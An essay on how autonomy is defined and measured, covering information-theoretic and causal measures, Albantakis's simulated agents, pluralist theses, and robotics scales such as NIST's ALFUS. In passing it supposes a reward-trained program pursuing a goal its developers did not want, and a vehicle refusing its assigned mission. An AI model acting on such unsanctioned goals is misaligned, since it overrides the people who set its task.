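Krakauer and colleagues propose calculating where a system's boundary lies. Their procedure starts with a few variables, adds others and keeps those that improve the system's prediction of its own future. They prove that neither measure of autonomy can fall as the system grows. This is a problem because adding an unrelated memory cell from the next room raises the score by one bit. Their second criterion, a fall in the new information that flows in from the environment, *I*(*S*′;*E*∣*S*), helps exclude the cell because adding it leaves that quantity unchanged.

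Researchers must also choose what to record and how often. Krakauer and colleagues note that the regularities may disappear over very short or very long intervals, and hope that the search itself will identify the right scale. Without an agreed scale, comparing a bacterium with a cleaning robot means little. A researcher who records a thousand protein levels in the bacterium, but only the battery charge and position of the robot, gives the bacterium far more entropy simply by recording more variables.

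### Prediction from a system's own past

Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, bases a measure of autonomy on a statistical idea that economists use. One variable "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other that already use the other's own past. Seth's G-autonomy is how much a variable's own past improves predictions of it that already use its environment's past. Suppose predictions of a robot's speed from the past of its surroundings alone have an error variance of 4, and adding the robot's past speeds cuts the variance to 1. Taking the logarithm of the ratio, as is usual for Granger causality, gives a G-autonomy of ln 4, or about 1.39.

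G-autonomy is closely related to Bertschinger's proposal. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, show that for normally distributed data, Granger causality is exactly twice the corresponding quantity of information. By the same algebra, G-autonomy is twice the conditional measure when that measure uses past states instead of present ones and natural logarithms instead of bits. The robot's G-autonomy of 1.39 therefore corresponds to 1 bit. Barrett and colleagues also extend G-autonomy to groups of variables, which matters for any system with more than one working part.

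In Seth's simulations of predation, G-autonomy rose as the agents adapted through evolution, which is some evidence that the measure tracks a useful property. But G-autonomy measures prediction, not control. As *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) points out, Granger causality is not strictly causal, and the result depends on the regression method and on which variables the researcher selects. If the operator of a remote-controlled robot changes its speed only occasionally, and nobody records the operator's signals, the robot's past speed predicts its next speed very well and the robot looks autonomous.

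### Gershenson's ratio

A measure that bears the name of autopoiesis is further from the biological idea than any of these. Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson (2013), in *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, begin with entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which they call emergence, *E*. (This *E* is not the environment.) Self-organization is its opposite, *S* = 1 − *E*, and complexity is the balance between the two:

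*C* = 4 × *E* × *S*

Complexity is zero for a constant signal and for pure noise, and reaches 1 halfway between them. "Autopoiesis" is the system's complexity divided by that of its environment.

The ratio contains no term for the production of information, or even for influence between the system and its environment. A signal that is 1 a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.81 and therefore a complexity of about 0.61. If the environment emits this signal and the system merely copies it one step later, both have the same complexity and the ratio is 1. Yet Fernández and colleagues require the measure to be zero when the environment produces all of the system's information. If the environment emits fair coin tosses instead, its complexity is zero, and any system with nonzero complexity gets an infinite score.

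Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of order does not distinguish order produced by the system from order produced by its environment. They compare it to temperature, which is the same whether a substance was heated from outside or by its own chemistry. The comparison is fair for a measure of order, but autonomy depends on where the order comes from. They also computed the ratio for pairs of randomly wired on-off networks in which an outer network of 96 nodes drove an inner one of 32. The average ranged from 0.39 to 3.41 and was highest for a sparsely connected inner network in a chaotic environment, where chaos made the denominator small.

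The ratio may still be useful to engineers. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, connects it to W. Ross Ashby's principle that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever it controls. For self-organizing traffic lights, the ratio was above 1 at almost all traffic densities, and the lights performed furthest from the theoretical optimum at the densities where it fell below 1. Gershenson calls the lights "self-producing" only in their organization, not in their physical parts. But the ratio can't establish even that, because a system can take all of its organization from something else and still score 1, as the copying example shows.

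### Intervening instead of observing

Observing a matched pair can't show whether the system's next state depends on its own state or its environment's, because *S*′ = *S* and *S*′ = *E* would produce the same data. An experimenter can find out by forcing *S* to differ from *E* and watching which one *S*′ follows. Bertschinger and colleagues use this principle to define a causal version of their measure, which applies when we know how the variables interact. The causal version doesn't help with the toggle lamp, because the lamp's state and the button press jointly determine the outcome.

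Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, raise a related objection to measures based on correlation. These can't separate a system's contributions from its environment's, so they are little help in finding the boundary between the two. Aguilera and Di Paolo instead use integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. To compute it, one cuts a system in two, replaces the signals across the cut with noise and measures how much the system's behaviour changes. The score is the smallest change that any cut produces. A score of zero means that the "system" is really two systems, or a one-way chain. In their models of infinitely many interacting units, integration grew without limit near the critical point between disorder and order. Their version of the measure could also detect simple cases in which an agent modulates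 its coupling with its environment, the asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require of agents.

Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) applied the same theory to a model of cell division in fission yeast in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*. The model represents nine proteins as on-off switches and reproduces the order in which they appear as the cell divides. One protein sends signals but receives none, so it can't belong to an integrated whole. The other eight together had more integrated information (0.431) than any smaller group. They contained 49 mechanisms that could not be cut without loss, and 41 of these involved more than one protein.

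This partly answers Barandiaran and colleagues' worry that a machine is one thing only because an observer treats it as one. Here the causal structure determines the boundary, so no one has to see the eight proteins as a unit. But the boundary encloses only those proteins, not the cell, and Marshall and colleagues say that the model covers only a small fraction of the interactions in real yeast. The score also doesn't depend on whether any part makes another, so eight logic gates with the same connections and rules would also score 0.431.

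### Albantakis's comparison

Albantakis (2021) tested how far these measures agree by applying them to simulated agents whose workings were completely known. Each agent had a small network of on-off units: four or five sensors, up to four hidden units and three motor units. The connections and the rule each unit followed evolved through mutation and selection. Agents could therefore end up equally good at the task with very different networks.

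The task was to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. An agent earned points for each location it visited along the path and for finishing early, and lost a quarter of a point for every step off it. In the simplest version, the symbols always meant the same thing. In a harder version, the meanings of two symbols were set at random in each trial, so an agent had to discover which meant left and remember it. The hardest version had four symbols with random meanings. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version, for 50,000 generations in the simplest and 150,000 in the others, and took one agent from each final generation. Of these 150, 97 agents completed every path: 50 in the simplest version, 31 in the harder one and 16 in the hardest. All 97 also completed two maps they had not encountered during evolution.

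Agents that evolved with random symbols had more hidden units, averaging about 3.4 compared with 1.9. In every version, some agents had loops linking several hidden units, while others passed signals between units in only one direction. Two agents in the hardest version managed without sensing the turn symbols.

| Family | Main quantities compared | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Number of units and connections; size of the largest group in which every unit can affect every other | Wiring |
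| Informational | *I*(*S*′;*S*); *I*(*S*′;*S*∣*E*), with four steps of sensor history standing in for *E*; information shared by sensors and motors; closure to information from outside | Recorded activity |
| Causal | Interventional versions of the two autonomy measures; integrated information; the hidden units' share in causing each movement | Response to forced states |
| Dynamical | Time the network takes to settle when its inputs stay fixed; how repetitive its activity is | Recorded activity and response to forced states |

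The two informational measures of autonomy had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, and their causal counterparts had a correlation of 0.93. Agents with larger loops also tended to have more causal structure, with a correlation of 0.80. Because the agents were deterministic, the unconditional measure, which is meant to capture self-determination, had a correlation of 0.99 with plain entropy. In this sample, it was therefore almost the same as a measure of how varied an agent's states were.

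The conditional measure was close to 0 bits for agents that had evolved on the simplest version of the task and about 1 bit for the rest, and it hardly varied among agents from the same version. It seems to have measured the task, which required an agent to remember one bit, rather than the agent. The causal version of the measure varied considerably among agents that did the same task equally well. If the causal version is the better guide, two agents that behave identically can differ greatly in autonomy, and tests of behaviour alone could not detect the difference.

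Integrated information had no clear correlation with closure to information from outside, although both supposedly capture a system's separateness from its environment. The hidden units' share in causing movements correlated with none of the other measures of autonomy. In one agent from the simplest version, that share was high even though the agent had no integrated information and scored low on causal self-determination. Ranking the three versions by the complexity of their recorded activity gave the reverse of the order that Albantakis found after forcing the networks into every possible state.

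### Should memory count?

The single bit of "autonomous" information in the agents that had to remember ultimately came from the environment. An agent learned early in a trial what a symbol meant and remembered it, but four steps of sensor history were usually too few to show where that information came from. Albantakis suggests that the bit might vanish if more history were included, and that with a long enough history the conditional measure may pick up only random noise in the system's own units.

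This result is hard to accept when applied to a person. Suppose a patient refuses an operation because of something she saw happen to her mother twenty years ago. Her decision counts as coming from within if we condition on the last hour, but much less of it does if we condition on her whole life, and perhaps only noise. Yet drawing on her own past seems to be part of deciding for herself. Boden, by contrast, counts inner mechanisms shaped by a system's history towards autonomy. Albantakis takes a middle position, that memory may be discounted for some purposes but not altogether, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

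### Several facets or an unfinished science

Two measures can disagree and still measure the same thing. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers, calibrated at the same two points, gave different readings in between. Physicists found a theory that explained the discrepancy, and did not conclude that temperature has several facets. Something similar has happened on a small scale with autonomy. Seth's measure and Bertschinger's turned out to be nearly the same for well-behaved data, and interventions settle the case of the matched pair.

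Researchers are also still learning what their measures detect. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) found that a measure designed to detect emergence, meaning properties that belong to a whole and not to its parts, was positive for the centre of mass of a group of randomly moving particles. The measure was apparently responding to the autonomy of the centre of mass, whose position helps to predict its own future, and not to any higher-order mechanism.

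The toggle lamp is different because its rule is simple and fully known, yet one measure is 0 and the other is 1. No further experiment could remove the difference, so someone has to choose whether to measure how well the lamp's state predicts the future by itself or how much it adds for someone who can see the button. Much the same is true of Albantakis's agents, whose connections were all recorded. A network's integration and its hidden units' contribution to the agent's movements are different properties, so measuring them more precisely wouldn't make them the same. Albantakis therefore sorts the measures under three headings: self-determination, closure and agency.

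This is good evidence that "how far a system determines itself" covers more than one question. It is weaker evidence about how the answers are related in nature, because it comes from 97 tiny networks that evolved to do one task. In bacteria or brains, the same quantities might rise and fall together. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) applied the separate quantities to somewhat larger systems, agents trained to collect food on a grid or to memorize a repeating pattern. Particular terms of the decomposed information correlated strongly with how much reward an agent earned and how it coped with disturbed observations.

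A defender of a single measure could choose integrated information, since Albantakis argues that any system that has it also has some self-determination and closure. By that measure, the agent whose hidden units did much to cause its movements would not be autonomous at all, because it had no integrated information. One can defend that verdict by saying that a network without loops is not a unit, and so has no self that could govern it. But this defence relies on the biologists' argument from unity, which can't be derived from the correlations.

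These scores also don't measure self-production. Albantakis leaves it out because the agents' networks stay fixed for life, though some of the measures could apply to a description of a cell's self-maintaining processes. A high score would show that the cell's chemistry largely determines its own next state, but we would still have to trace which constraints depend on which others to show that the chemistry also made the cell.

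## The case for several facets

The gap between such scores and self-production resembles a dilemma that Froese and colleagues described in artificial-life research in 2007. Definitions based on behaviour fitted almost anything. Stan Franklin's included a Mars rover that people steer by remote control. Rolf Pfeifer's was stricter and required robots to work "without human intervention, supervision, or instruction". Randall Beer's required systems to satisfy goals by their own actions but allowed the goals to come from outside, and it covered at least all animals and autonomous robots. Many machines and every organism pass such tests easily, so the tests are little use for measuring progress.

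Definitions based on self-production are more exact but apply to little besides organisms. A welding robot is not autonomous at all by such a definition, and a better welding robot would be no closer to being autonomous.

### Two dimensions and a ladder

Froese and colleagues treat behavioural and constitutive autonomy as two dimensions rather than rival definitions. They ask whether artificial agents had become more autonomous since the first European conference on artificial life, more than ten years earlier. Their answer differs for each dimension, so a single yes or no would have left part of it out. The agents' behaviour had become more autonomous, but most research had not addressed how an agent's identity, or the limits it must stay within, could arise from the agent's own operations.

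Neither dimension has an agreed measure. For behaviour, Froese and colleagues suggest borrowing from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where one measure of stability is how quickly a system returns to a state after a disturbance. For constitution, they cite two attempts to define degrees of autonomy. Mark Bickhard grades systems by how actively they contribute to their own persistence, and Barandiaran and Moreno look at how many of its own constraints a system generates.

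Another suggestion, which Froese and colleagues credit to Barry McMullin, is to rank systems by how demanding their organization is, from negative feedback (responding to a change in a way that counteracts it) through homeostasis to autopoiesis. This order roughly follows the shift from engineers' usage to biologists'. Froese and colleagues say that the terms need sharper definitions before anyone can measure autonomy this way. The lower two steps are hard to tell apart, since a thermostat's negative feedback is already homeostasis in the ordinary sense. At best, the ranking grades constitutive autonomy, and it leaves out most of what roboticists care about. It may place a driverless car that can cross a city no higher than a thermostat, and it puts a bacterium and a person together on the top step.

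Froese and colleagues hoped to present the two dimensions as two aspects of one concept, life. There is good reason to connect them in animals. Beer's models of behaviour took an animal's existence for granted and treated the conditions that would kill it as a fixed limit on what it could do. But Beer called this separation somewhat artificial, because an animal's behaviour is closely connected to the way it produces itself. It is less clear that the connection holds for anything that is not alive.

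### Two intuitions about control

Boden reached a similar view by a different route, starting from two conflicting intuitions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, explained an ant's winding path as a series of simple reactions to bumps in the ground. Such an ant seems to lack autonomy because its surroundings dictate where it goes. But researchers in situated robotics, who built robots that react directly to their surroundings, thought a robot lacked autonomy if it carried out a plan written in advance.

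Boden reconciles the intuitions by arguing that autonomy has "several dimensions, and many gradations". The worry about the ant is whether anything inside it, shaped by its past, affects how it responds to the ground, while the worry about the planning robot is where its inner mechanisms came from. Both worries can be justified, because a system can do well in one respect and badly in the other.

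The machines of the time fit this view. Boden describes experiments in which simulated evolution shaped the control networks of insect-like robots. If a robot's task didn't require its whiskers, the network could lose its links to them and use the spare units for vision, though no designer had planned this. But she thought artificial insects were no help in understanding conscious deliberation, her third respect. She considered the old planning programs more useful for that, because they worked on problems at several levels.

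Boden still treats autonomy as one quantity. She writes that an individual has more of it the more its behaviour comes from self-generated mechanisms that respond to the situation and remain open to revision. She doesn't say how to weigh these criteria against each other, so if one robot's control is more self-generated and another's is more open to revision, her account doesn't settle which robot is more autonomous.

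### Doing a task and choosing a goal

The philosopher Pim Haselager argued in 2005 that roboticists and philosophers meant different things by autonomy, and so were not disagreeing. In robotics the word had come to mean performing tasks independently, while philosophers were mostly interested in the capacity to choose one's own goals. A roboticist who reports that a machine ran for a month without help does not contradict a philosopher who says that it has no autonomy.

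*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* places autonomy on a single spectrum, from weak autonomy over means to strong autonomy over goals. This is somewhat plausible, because there is no sharp line between means and goals. Suppose a gardener's employer asks for "something nice by the gate" and she decides to grow roses there. Growing roses is a means to her employer's goal, but it is also a goal she has set herself.

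Haselager asked what makes a goal one's own, a question this spectrum leaves out. Someone under hypnosis might form new goals that aren't her own in the relevant sense. Haselager suggested that goals belong to a system because it continually tries to keep its body stable. If so, autonomy as philosophers understand it depends partly on the kind biologists study.

### Four theses that people run together

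The claim that autonomy has several facets can mean at least four things, which differ in what finding one facet in a system is evidence of.

Autonomy might be one property with several dimensions, as Boden and Froese and colleagues think. Colour, for example, has hue, saturation and brightness, but knowing a paint's hue is not enough to know its brightness. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* similarly describes an agent's goals using a "cognitive light cone", which represents how far the goals reach in space and time, along with further dimensions such as their complexity. These dimensions are related but need not vary together. A honey bee may pursue destinations over a wide area while its goals have little reach in time.

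The various kinds of autonomy might instead form a family. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games have no single feature in common. Chess has an opponent and a winner, patience has no opponent, and a child bouncing a ball against a wall has neither. They are all games because of overlapping similarities. On this view, calling something a game implies that it has some of the usual features, but having one of them is not evidence that it has any particular other. Collins and colleagues take this approach to robots in teams.

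In Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, a common cause keeps a kind's features together. Sparrows have feathers, beaks and hollow bones because they share an ancestry and a way of developing, and a sparrow that has lost its feathers is still a sparrow. Boyd called such groupings homeostatic property clusters. The idea of bio-agency suggests a candidate for the common cause of autonomy's facets. *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018) describes the adaptive and norm-governed behaviour of organisms as arising from their biological autonomy. On this view, one facet is good evidence for another only where that cause is at work.

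Finally, "autonomy" might be like "bank", one word for unrelated things. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) come close to this view when they insist on a basic difference between the normative meaning of autonomy in human life and its descriptive meaning in engineering. They warn that using human terms for technical functions leads people to confuse what is with what ought to be. But two meanings can differ in this way and still be connected. For example, whether a patient has the right to refuse an operation depends partly on whether she can understand what it involves. Her ability to understand is a descriptive fact, and a moral or legal rule connects it to the right.

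| Thesis | What connects the facets | What one facet is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| One property, several dimensions | They are all aspects of the same property | That the other dimensions apply, but not how the system scores on them |
| Family resemblance | Overlapping similarities | Little about any particular other facet |
| Cluster with a common cause | A mechanism that produces them together | The other facets, wherever the mechanism operates |
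| Unrelated concepts | Only the word | Nothing |

The cluster thesis makes the boldest predictions, and they fit the contrast between organisms and machines. In a bacterium, the same metabolism powers movement, repair and regulation, while a machine has no such common cause. The dimensions thesis is compatible with almost any pattern of facets, so observing a particular pattern hardly confirms it.

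The best account of autonomy as a whole seems to be a mixture of the four theses. In living things, the facets cluster because they have a common cause. Robots resemble living things in some of these respects but lack that cause. There may be no valid inference between a robot's independence from its operator and a patient's right to decide without an extra moral premise. Applying only one thesis to every use of the word will probably lead to some wrong inferences.

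### A working list

The list below is compiled from the literature and is not a standard. Someone with different purposes could reasonably divide it differently.

| Facet | Test |
|---|---|
| Operating without direction | Does it carry on with its activity when nobody is steering or instructing it? |
| Obtaining energy and resources | Does it get what it runs on by its own activity, without anyone delivering it? |
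| Self-production | Do its processes make the parts that carry them out, and a boundary around them? |
| Adaptive regulation | Does it respond to a dangerous trend before reaching its viability limits? |
| Originating goals | Does it pursue any end that no designer or user set, other than as a means to one they did set? |
| Governing oneself by reasons | Does it change course because it recognizes a reason against what it is doing? |
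| Freedom from another's authority | Is it true that nobody else is entitled to overrule its decision? |

Robotics is usually concerned with operating without direction. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Kim, Anthis and Sebo, reports that the literature rarely went beyond one scale of human intervention. Rodney Brooks also required a robot to carry its own power supply. The test for obtaining energy is stricter, because a full battery doesn't show that a robot can get another one. Self-production comes from Maturana and Varela, and adaptive regulation from Di Paolo. The next two facets reflect philosophers' interest in choosing goals and Boden's interest in reflection, a concern related to earlier ideas in Kant. Freedom from another's authority is the autonomy of the Greek city-state, and it survives in what Wheeler describes as some regions' aspirations to independence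 from external powers.

Cases that have one facet of autonomy but lack another are easy to find. A tapeworm builds its own body but depends on its host to find and digest its food. A solar-powered weather buoy collects its own energy but builds nothing. A prisoner may reason as well as her guards, but they have the right to overrule her about where she sleeps.

The tests require different kinds of evidence. An engineer could find out whether a buoy collects its own energy by watching it for a week. Watching could not establish that nobody is entitled to overrule a decision, because that depends on laws, contracts or moral principles. Some questions about goals depend on the past. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* applies the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's history affects whether it is autonomous, and argues that a robot could have every capacity needed for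 moral agency and still lack autonomy because of how it came to be. If that is right, the robot's present abilities can't settle whether it is autonomous.

The test for originating goals is the weakest of the seven. A program trained by reward might end up pursuing a goal that its developers neither chose nor wanted. It would pass the test because no designer or user set that goal, but an accident of training doesn't sound much like self-rule. Requiring that nothing outside the system produced the goal would be too strict, because people get their goals from parents, friends and evolution, so nobody would pass. The test needs an account of when a goal is one's own, and Haselager's is only one proposal.

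### The same argument about life

Philosophers of biology have had a similar dispute over the definition of life. Machery (2012), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, argues that defining life is either impossible or pointless, depending on which concept of life people have in mind.

If they mean the everyday concept, he thinks psychology rules out a definition. People recognize typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones, which is hard to explain if they are checking each case against a list of necessary conditions. If the concept of murder contained the concept of killing plus extra conditions, one might also expect people to take longer to process "murder" than "kill", but they don't. The leading theories of concepts disagree about much, but none treats everyday concepts as definitions.

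If life is meant as a scientific concept, no single definition suits every science. A definition that requires Darwinian evolution suits a laboratory, where researchers can observe whether their chemicals evolve. It is much less useful in a search for life on another planet, which won't last long enough to observe evolution. Researchers on the origin of life need a permissive definition that covers very simple systems, while anyone who wants to show that a computer program is alive should meet a demanding one. Machery expects disagreements to shrink within a science as it advances, but not across sciences, because they are trying to explain different things.

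His second argument applies to autonomy at least as well as to life. Biologists who disagree about whether viruses are alive still agree that dogs and oak trees are, but researchers disagree about even the standard examples of autonomy. A roboticist might call a driverless car clearly autonomous, while a biologist who follows Varela would say it clearly isn't. The argument from everyday concepts applies less well to autonomy, because several of the disputed senses are technical ones that most people never use.

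In *What Lives?* (2025), Bender, Kofman and colleagues mapped the disagreement about how to define life. They collected definitions of up to about three sentences from 68 researchers in different disciplines, and had three language models rate how far each pair agreed, from −1 (opposed) to 1 (aligned). An algorithm then used the average ratings to group the definitions into eight clusters. The two largest, labelled "Cognitive Autonomy" and "Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems", held 45 of the 68 definitions. *Biological Theory* published the analysis, according to *What is Life?* (2026), a special issue containing the contributors' full email discussion.

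Bender and colleagues see one continuous landscape of views with no sharp divisions. The clusters were not very firm. Each model's ratings alone gave between seven and eleven clusters, and only 53.7% of pairs of definitions were consistently together or consistently apart across all three models. Froese's own definition was among the hardest to place. The supplementary analysis by GPT-4o, one of the models, has a cluster of 15 definitions called "Self-Maintaining Agency". By GPT-4o's count, ten of them mention self-maintenance and nine mention agency or goals, so neither feature in the label belongs to every member, as one would expect of a family resemblance.

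But the study measured similarity between sentences, not between living things, and the researchers were hand-picked. It shows that informed people describe life in overlapping ways, but it can't show whether the things they describe have a common nature yet to be discovered. People also described water in various ways before chemists identified it as H₂O.

This is a problem for Froese and colleagues, who hope to unite the dimensions of autonomy under the concept of life. If researchers can't agree on what life is, they can't yet use the concept to explain how the dimensions fit together. A successful theory of living systems might make this possible later, but it would have to explain how self-production and behaviour are connected, not just put both under one name.

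### What belongs on the list?

Critics of pluralism can fairly ask why the list has these seven entries and not others, such as intelligence, unpredictability or privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that concepts of life based on similarity to a typical case need an account of which similarities matter, how much, and why.

One practical reply is that each entry is there because some field needs to know about it. In *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*, Schoenmakers (2023) similarly defends definitions of life as tools that guide research. For example, astronomers can measure little more than the light from distant planets, so a useful definition for them picks out gases that carbon-based life would probably produce. But usefulness alone is too broad a criterion, because engineers also need to know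 a robot's weight, which is not a facet of its autonomy.

A better reply is that every entry concerns whether the system or something else determines a particular matter, such as the system's movements, supplies, parts or goals, or who has the final say. This excludes weight and intelligence. It also excludes unpredictability, since a coin toss is unpredictable but doesn't determine anything about itself. The remaining candidates can then be chosen by how useful they are to list. This reply works, but it means accepting that the facets have something in common.

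### Is self-government the common core?

A defender of a single definition will use that concession to argue that autonomy may just be self-governance, and that the facets are only places where it applies. Even Froese and colleagues thought that a concern with self-governance united most uses of the word, and Wheeler defines an autonomous entity as one with the capacity for self-governance "in some relevant sense of that term".

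If autonomy is defined as self-government in the relevant sense, most of the definition's content lies in the words "relevant sense". The word "independent" works in the same way. A country can be independent in its energy supply, its courts or its foreign policy, and in each case the word means that outsiders do not control the matter in question. But no one can infer from a country's oil reserves that its foreign policy is independent. Self-government is a common core in that it gives the facets of autonomy a common form, but anyone testing a new system for it must first choose a facet, and the result does not carry over to the other facets.

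The biologists' argument from unity gives a stronger version of the objection. If only self-production makes a self, all the other facets require it, and a machine that lacks it is autonomous only figuratively.

For some facets this seems too demanding. An engineer testing whether a buoy collects its own energy needs only a serial number to identify the buoy. A court can determine whether a town has the authority to set its own taxes without asking whether the town produces itself. The objection is stronger for originating goals, because a goal has to belong to something, and a serial number doesn't explain how a goal could belong to a system. If Haselager is right that bodily self-maintenance is what makes a system's goals its own, a system without it can't pass a properly stated test for that facet.

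That dependence would not make the two facets the same, since an organism might maintain itself without having any goals in the philosophers' sense. But it would mean that nobody could fill in each line of an autonomy profile independently of the others.

### Comparing profiles

The remaining worry is that pluralism makes comparison impossible. Schoenmakers reports a version of this worry from Amilburu, Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo, who object that pragmatic definitions of life can neither separate the living from the non-living nor help unify biology. He answers that biologists have explained a great deal about living things without a unified theory. This is a good answer for fields that work separately, but it is less satisfying for questions that cross fields, such as whether a robot that needs no supervision has goals of its own.

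Systems can still be compared facet by facet, as Froese and colleagues' two answers about artificial agents show, but pluralism often rules out an overall ranking. If one system has every facet that another has and at least one more, we can reasonably call it more autonomous. Otherwise the verdict depends on how much each facet counts. Seven yes-or-no tests allow 128 different profiles, and two picked at random would have only about a one-in-four chance of being rankable without weighting the facets. Real systems might be easier to rank, because facets that occur together give fewer conflicting results.

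Someone who wants a single autonomy score can weight the facets and defend those weights for a particular purpose. An insurer might count only operation without direction, and a philosopher might count only goals and reasons. A list of facets therefore can't produce one ranking for every purpose, but a single definition that ignored most of the facets would hardly be an improvement.

Even a comparison on one facet can mislead if the test means different things in different fields. An oak tree can operate without direction for three hundred years, longer than any robot has, but the two durations are not comparable because the oak has no task to finish and nobody is trying to steer it. A roboticist who asks how long a machine can run unsupervised is asking about a job that a human operator would otherwise have to do.

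## How robotics and AI research divide autonomy

Engineers first measured a machine's autonomy by how much of the operator's job it had taken over. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, ranging from a person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting while ignoring the person. Many researchers have since adapted the scale, and its central idea still dominates robotics. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction that had "autonomy" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those defined autonomy by how little a human operator was involved.

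### Why a single scale failed

A single scale works for a machine with one function, but most robots have several. A cleaning robot may plan an efficient route through a whole flat and still need a person to free it from the fringe of a rug. Lodwich (2016), in *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, objects to general levels for this reason: a machine can be very flexible about high-level activities and helpless at basic ones, or the reverse. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman had already noted that such scales are most useful for one subtask at a time. A rating for the whole machine is in effect an average, so it doesn't show which functions need help. Lodwich also reports that the US Department of Defense warned against putting effort into models of autonomy levels and had found it cheaper and more satisfactory to optimize systems for selected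 scenarios.

The scale also treats control as a fixed quantity divided between the person and the robot, so that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. Kim and colleagues give the counterexample of a drone swarm and a remotely operated robot. Both can require a lot of work from their operators, but the swarm also does a lot by itself, while the other robot would be idle without its operator. Kim and colleagues therefore separate operational autonomy (how little the operator does while the robot runs) from intentional autonomy (how much the robot itself does in pursuit of goals). When the operator and the robot both contribute, they call this shared autonomy. Their taxonomy also includes non-deterministic autonomy, which depends on human involvement before the robot starts running, and cognitive and physical autonomy, which concern what the robot displays while it runs.

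These distinctions may explain why one study found that people trusted robots more when the robots had more autonomy, while another found that they trusted them less. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first study measured autonomy by how little people intervened and the second by the robot's cognitive abilities, in which case the results don't conflict. But only three of the papers they reviewed defined autonomy as intentional, so the taxonomy is more a proposal to roboticists than a description of how they define autonomy.

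### ALFUS

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together government agencies that were buying or building unmanned vehicles. They wanted a common vocabulary for specifying what a vehicle must do and testing whether it could. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) defines autonomy as a vehicle's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act "to achieve its goals as assigned by its human operator(s)". This definition leaves out the philosophers' question of whether a system can choose its own goals, so a vehicle that refused its mission and chose a better one would not count as more autonomous.

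The working group began with levels of autonomy but later renamed its central concept "contextual autonomous capability". NIST explains the change with the example of a washing machine, which needs no help during a wash cycle, but that alone does not make it highly autonomous. The group therefore rated a vehicle's independence together with the difficulty of its mission and surroundings.

| Axis | Examples of what the evaluator records |
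|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Number of subtasks and of vehicles involved; precision required; share of the mission that the vehicle can perform without a prepared plan |
| Environmental complexity | Share of possible moves that are acceptable; how quickly and predictably conditions change |
| Human independence | Share of mission time in which the operator interacts with the vehicle; whether the operator assigns whole missions or controls individual motors |

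Each axis score is a weighted average of the measurements under it. The framework can then help estimate risk. If a mission requires more than the vehicle can manage on any axis, the risk grows with the shortfall. NIST allows averaging the three scores into one but calls the result "probably an over-simplified index".

### One robot in two rooms

Suppose a cleaning robot has an hour to clean the floor of an empty room, then an hour to clean a room of the same size full of chairs, cables and toys. The mission is the same in both rooms, so its complexity stays the same, say 3 out of 10.

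NIST suggests measuring the environment with a "solution ratio", the number of moves a robot could make divided by the number that would serve its task. If the robot can go in eight directions and all eight are acceptable, the ratio is 8/8 = 1. If furniture leaves only two acceptable directions, it is 8/2 = 4. If the robot is under a sofa with no way out, the ratio is infinite. NIST leaves open how to turn these ratios into scores, so this example uses them directly and gives the two rooms scores of 1 and 4.

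In the empty room the robot needs no help, so it scores 10 for human independence. In the crowded room its owner spends nine minutes of the hour, or 15% of the time, freeing it, which lowers the score to 8.5.

| | Empty room | Crowded room |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | 3 | 3 |
| Environmental complexity | 1 | 4 |
| Human independence | 10 | 8.5 |
| Average with equal weights | 4.7 | 5.2 |

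On the old scale of human involvement, the robot is less autonomous in the crowded room. On an equally weighted average of the three scores, it is more autonomous there, because the gain for working in a harder room outweighs the loss for needing help. If human independence counts for more than half of the total and the other two axes share the rest equally, it is again less autonomous in the crowded room, though the robot itself has not changed. The three separate scores are more useful to the owner, who learns that the robot can clean an empty room alone but needs rescuing in a crowded one.

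The solution ratio does not capture all of the difficulty, since a wide doorway and a gap barely wider than the robot might leave the same number of acceptable moves. NIST therefore rates difficulty separately, and classifies a passage as "highly restrictive" if it is only about 5% wider than the vehicle. The ratio also depends on the particular robot, although NIST describes it as independent of the system. A robot that could roll over cables would have more acceptable moves, so the same room would score as simpler.

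The axes also overlap. Advance planning by people affects both mission complexity and human independence, and one measure of the environment depends on the vehicle's ability to recognize objects in it. NIST also treats a vehicle as more independent if it can sense and understand more of its surroundings. ALFUS therefore doesn't separate autonomy from competence, and its designers didn't intend it to, because they wanted to know whether a vehicle could do a job.

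### Able, allowed, and independent of whom

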